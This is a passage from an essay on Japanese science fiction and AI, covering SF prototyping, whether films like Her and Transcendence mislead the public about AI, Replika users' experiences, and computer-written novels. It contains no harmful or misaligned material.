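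Hirotaka Osawa has turned this into a method called SF prototyping. Participants write a science fiction story to imagine a future society in detail, then use it to examine the ethics and institutions of the present. He was president of Japan's association of science fiction and fantasy writers for two years from 2022, the first who was not a professional writer, and has directed a science fiction research centre at Keio since 2024. He argues that AI is starting to pose questions, run experiments and derive theories by itself, and may do in days what takes a person a year. He concludes that people will need to imagine futures that do not simply extend past data. This is a reasonable argument for imagining widely, but a weaker one for trusting the results, since a vivid story can make an unlikely future feel likely. The profile describes no case in which the method led a company or a ministry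 to a better decision.

### Does fiction mislead the public?

Many AI researchers are less friendly to science fiction, complaining that people form opinions about AI from films and television, where the technology is far ahead of anything that exists. Kimura reports this complaint and accepts part of it. He notes that a human actor usually plays the machine, following someone's guess about how an AI would behave. This is a worse problem than exaggeration, because the audience sees a real person thinking and feeling, and so assumes from the start that the machine has a mind. The complaint gets some support from MacDorman and colleagues, who found warmth toward robots among people unfamiliar with them.

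Kimura replies that fiction and research are harder to separate than the complaint suggests. Some researchers inflate expectations themselves. Engineers also need imagination, and popular entertainment sometimes stimulates it. He thinks researchers are reluctant to admit that these films also reflect real public feelings, including distrust of the people who build AI and anxiety about losing what seemed to make humans special.

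He tests this on American films. In *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, a talking operating system with no body. Kimura compared her with Replika, a companion chatbot, and read what its users were telling one another online. A middle-aged husband wrote that his young female Replika had given him back his energy and improved his marriage. Another user, worn out by people and no longer able to rely on them, had turned to the program instead. A woman had confided things she could tell nobody else because she assumed she was talking to a machine, then began to worry that an employee might be reading them. Kimura concluded that the film's world had already partly come true, though he noted that real companions could not yet talk as smoothly as Samantha, a gap that voice assistants have since mostly closed.

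His second example is less convincing. In *Transcendence* (2014), which AI researchers disliked, a dying scientist's wife uploads his mind to a computer. Kimura points to the Japanese neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe, who wrote in 2017 that he hoped to achieve something similar in about twenty years and later joined a start-up with that aim. Kimura concludes that there is no longer a gap between the popular image and the research frontier. But he also says that nobody has uploaded a mind and that there is no guarantee anyone will. Watanabe's hope doesn't address the researchers' complaint, which was about what the technology can do.

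The two sides are largely answering different questions. A viewer who leaves *Transcendence* believing that hospitals will soon upload patients has learned something false, even if the film expresses a real fear of death. *Her* can leave viewers wondering what it would be like to love something that talks to thousands of others at once, a question that some Replika users may face. Fiction is a poor guide to what machines will be able to do and when, but a better guide to what people will want from them and what will upset people about having them. Sena's example from *Doraemon* is useful in this second way, because anyone can ask whose intelligence Mikros has without expecting to buy it.

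### Machines that write fiction

Sena listed creativity among the keywords of his 2011 lecture, when a machine that could write a publishable story was still science fiction. Within five years, a team led by the AI researcher Hitoshi Matsubara had entered a computer-generated novel for the Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi prize, a literary award named after a Japanese science fiction writer. Dentsu-ho's *What "Creation" Means in an Era Where AI Writes Novels* (2016) responded to the entry by asking what creative writing would become.

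In May 2025 another science fiction writer, Kyosuke Higuchi, gave an invited talk to the society that Sena had addressed fourteen years earlier. In *The specific impact of generative AI on novel writing*, Higuchi (2025) treated it as common knowledge that AI can produce poems and novels. He thought the experience of people who write for a living was still scarce, so he described his own experiments with AI and how they had affected his work. The prediction in the *FIELDPLUS* essay that machines would not match human imagination for a long time already looked doubtful.

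Sena has continued to write fiction, including a 2019 novel based on *Black Jack*, a medical manga by Tezuka, the creator of *Astro Boy*. But his latest statement on AI that is easy to find outside Japanese print is the 2011 abstract, written more than a decade before ChatGPT. If he has published any views on generative AI, they are hard to find.
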